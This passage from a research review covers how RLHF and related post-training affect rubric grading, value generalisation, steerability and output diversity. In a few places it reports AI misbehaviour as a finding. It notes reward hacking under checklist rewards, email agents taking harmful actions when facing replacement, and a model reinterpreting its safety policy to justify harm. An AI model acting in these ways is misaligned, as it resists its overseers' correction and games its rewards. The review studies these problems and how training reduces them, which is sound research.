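Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the response only implied, or accepted statements that were on topic but did not make the required point.

A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Judges who used the rubric still preferred the model trained with the better grader, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The researchers suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded including content, which encourages long answers full of claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that optimising for completed checklists can lead to reward hacking, and adds that scoring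 each item separately takes many calls to the judge.

### The same examples, different values

Unlike rules, preference pairs and example responses are clear about the case at hand but leave open what the model should learn from it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this can matter, using training examples that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might care about affordability or favour American products.

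The researchers trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents, each about a different specification, a text that describes how a model should behave. One specification attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, the other to pro-American values. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents determined which general value each copy learned from the examples. Without the cheese examples, the documents had a weaker effect.

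The same procedure worked on more serious behaviour. The researchers wrote a specification about accepting shutdown and not protecting one's goals at any cost, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on short conversations. In fictional tests where an email agent learns that it may be replaced, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. The gap between the two methods shrank with more fine-tuning data and almost disappeared for one model.

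Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a specification. With five bare rules, Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. The rate of such misuse fell from 20% to 12% when the researchers added detailed subrules, and to 2% when they instead explained the values behind the rules. All of this used supervised fine-tuning, so whether documents would steer RLHF equally well is still untested.

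### Asking for one change and getting two

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how precisely users can control a trained model's rewrite of a text through the prompt. They scored texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and asked models for changes such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter". They divided the error into miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) and side effects (changes in any other direction).

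Larger models were better calibrated but still had large side effects. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters had the smallest side effects, yet its typical rewrite still changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in requested ones. When asked to make a text harder to read, it also made it more formal. It had more trouble with requests that went against this pattern, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Telling a smaller Llama model to change nothing else did not solve the problem.

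The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train that smaller model on requests to change either difficulty or formality, with the error as a negative reward.

| Average error | Total | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Reward for low total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward only for avoiding side effects | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

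Training made the requested change much more accurate but did not reduce side effects, partly because the untrained model returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects perfectly. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects led to large errors in the requested change. The text attributes have exact formulas, so a program could calculate the reward. Qualities that only people can judge should be harder to control this precisely.

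### Answering as someone else would

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of control, which they call in-context steerability. They gave a model a description of a task and some examples, such as one person's answers to survey questions, and tested how well it predicted the next answer. They compared the base and post-trained versions of three models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

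Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, but on eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability with examples in the prompt, it reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24. The drop in survey accuracy was often small, but the models became far too confident. On individual answers to a survey about values, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to under 2%.

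The researchers also tested whether a model could reproduce the spread of answers in a population, or of random draws from an urn. Post-trained models were further from the true distribution on all seven datasets. Because each post-trained model had been through its developer's full post-training process, these comparisons don't show how much of the difference RLHF caused.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated the effect of the training. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one end and measured each model's default, which is its answer to a neutral prompt, and its steerability. To measure steerability, they told the model to answer each question according to one end and then the other,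 and counted the question only if the model followed both instructions.

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning soon gave the favoured answer to nearly all new neutral questions. They were highly steerable at first, but became less so as training continued. The same happened with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made models less steerable after the same number of steps. The effects extended to topics outside the training data. Steerability declined later when models wrote freely than when they chose an option. Some models that would no longer choose the other side's option could still argue for it.

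A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. Researchers tested this by asking the model which of two answers expressed a given view. In most cases where steering the model towards a view failed, it also got this question wrong. A little further training on these recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90%, while leaving the model's default largely unchanged. So a developer may be able to keep a strong default without losing steerability. But the recognition and steering prompts were similarly worded, which may explain some of the improvement.

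The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided, with every label normally favouring the same end. In some RLHF runs, they reversed the labels on 25% or 45% of the training questions. Real preference data involve many values at once, so the experiment shows how one-sided training can affect steerability but doesn't measure how much steerability ordinary chat models have lost.

### Why answers become alike

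Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied. One cause is that optimisation magnifies small preferences. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally common, but raters choose the more familiar one 55% of the time. The familiar answer's reward is then 0.20 higher, and at β = 0.05 the ideal policy gives that answer 98% of the time. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) cites earlier work that traces part of the loss of diversity to biases in preference data.

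The format of the prompt also affects how varied a model's answers are. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. With the template, one model wrote almost entirely about science when asked for random news. One of the five models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect does not require RLHF.

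Several remedies change the reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of a model's four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two differs from only two of the other three, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. An equally good joke with a different idea keeps its 0.9.

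| Llama 3.1 8B | Distinct answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reward for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Reward for quality × diversity | 5.49 | 55.2% |

*Forty Shades of Blue* rewards a model for diversity only when a response reaches a minimum quality, so that the model isn't rewarded for nonsense. It also gives the model numbered roles, which users can leave out when they want a single standard answer. The method restored diversity and improved quality more than training on quality alone. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. The benchmark's diversity score is slightly inflated, because its classifier learned from the same human judgements as the classifier that rewarded diversity in training.

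Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear, and add a second penalty for departing from this target. If ordinary RLHF would produce a 95–5 split and the developer sets a target of 50–50, giving the two penalties equal weight would in theory produce a split of about 81–19. In two preliminary experiments, their method brought the spread of views on one value closer to its target while rewarding responses that favoured one side of another value.

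### Following instructions and covering the possibilities

One reply to these findings is that tuned models follow instructions far better than base models, which is why people use them. Sorensen and colleagues' own results support this reply. They gave models 22 tasks with many correct answers, sampled 100 answers to each, and counted the distinct valid ones.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models | Spectrum Tuning |
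|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, compared with over 70% of the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models therefore gave more different valid answers, even though they often repeated themselves. With three examples to show them what to do, the base models gave more, because their answers were more varied. Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' own method, fine-tunes a base model on many draws from the same source, such as different people's answers to one question. It did best with both prompts, but the resulting models did worse than ordinary post-trained models on general tests of ability.

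Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using open-ended programming tasks where they could run each program to see whether it worked and what it did. The valid programs from preference-tuned models were less varied than those from other models, but preference-tuned models wrote so many more valid programs that their output was more diverse overall.

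Tests of instruction following usually need only one valid response, so a model can give the same response every time without scoring lower. Predicting a stranger's survey answers requires the model to stay uncertain until the examples show what the person thinks, and matching a population requires it to give minority answers as often as that population does. Post-training can therefore improve instruction following but make models worse at the other two tasks. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, however, enough training in one direction also weakened the models' response to a plain instruction to take the other side.
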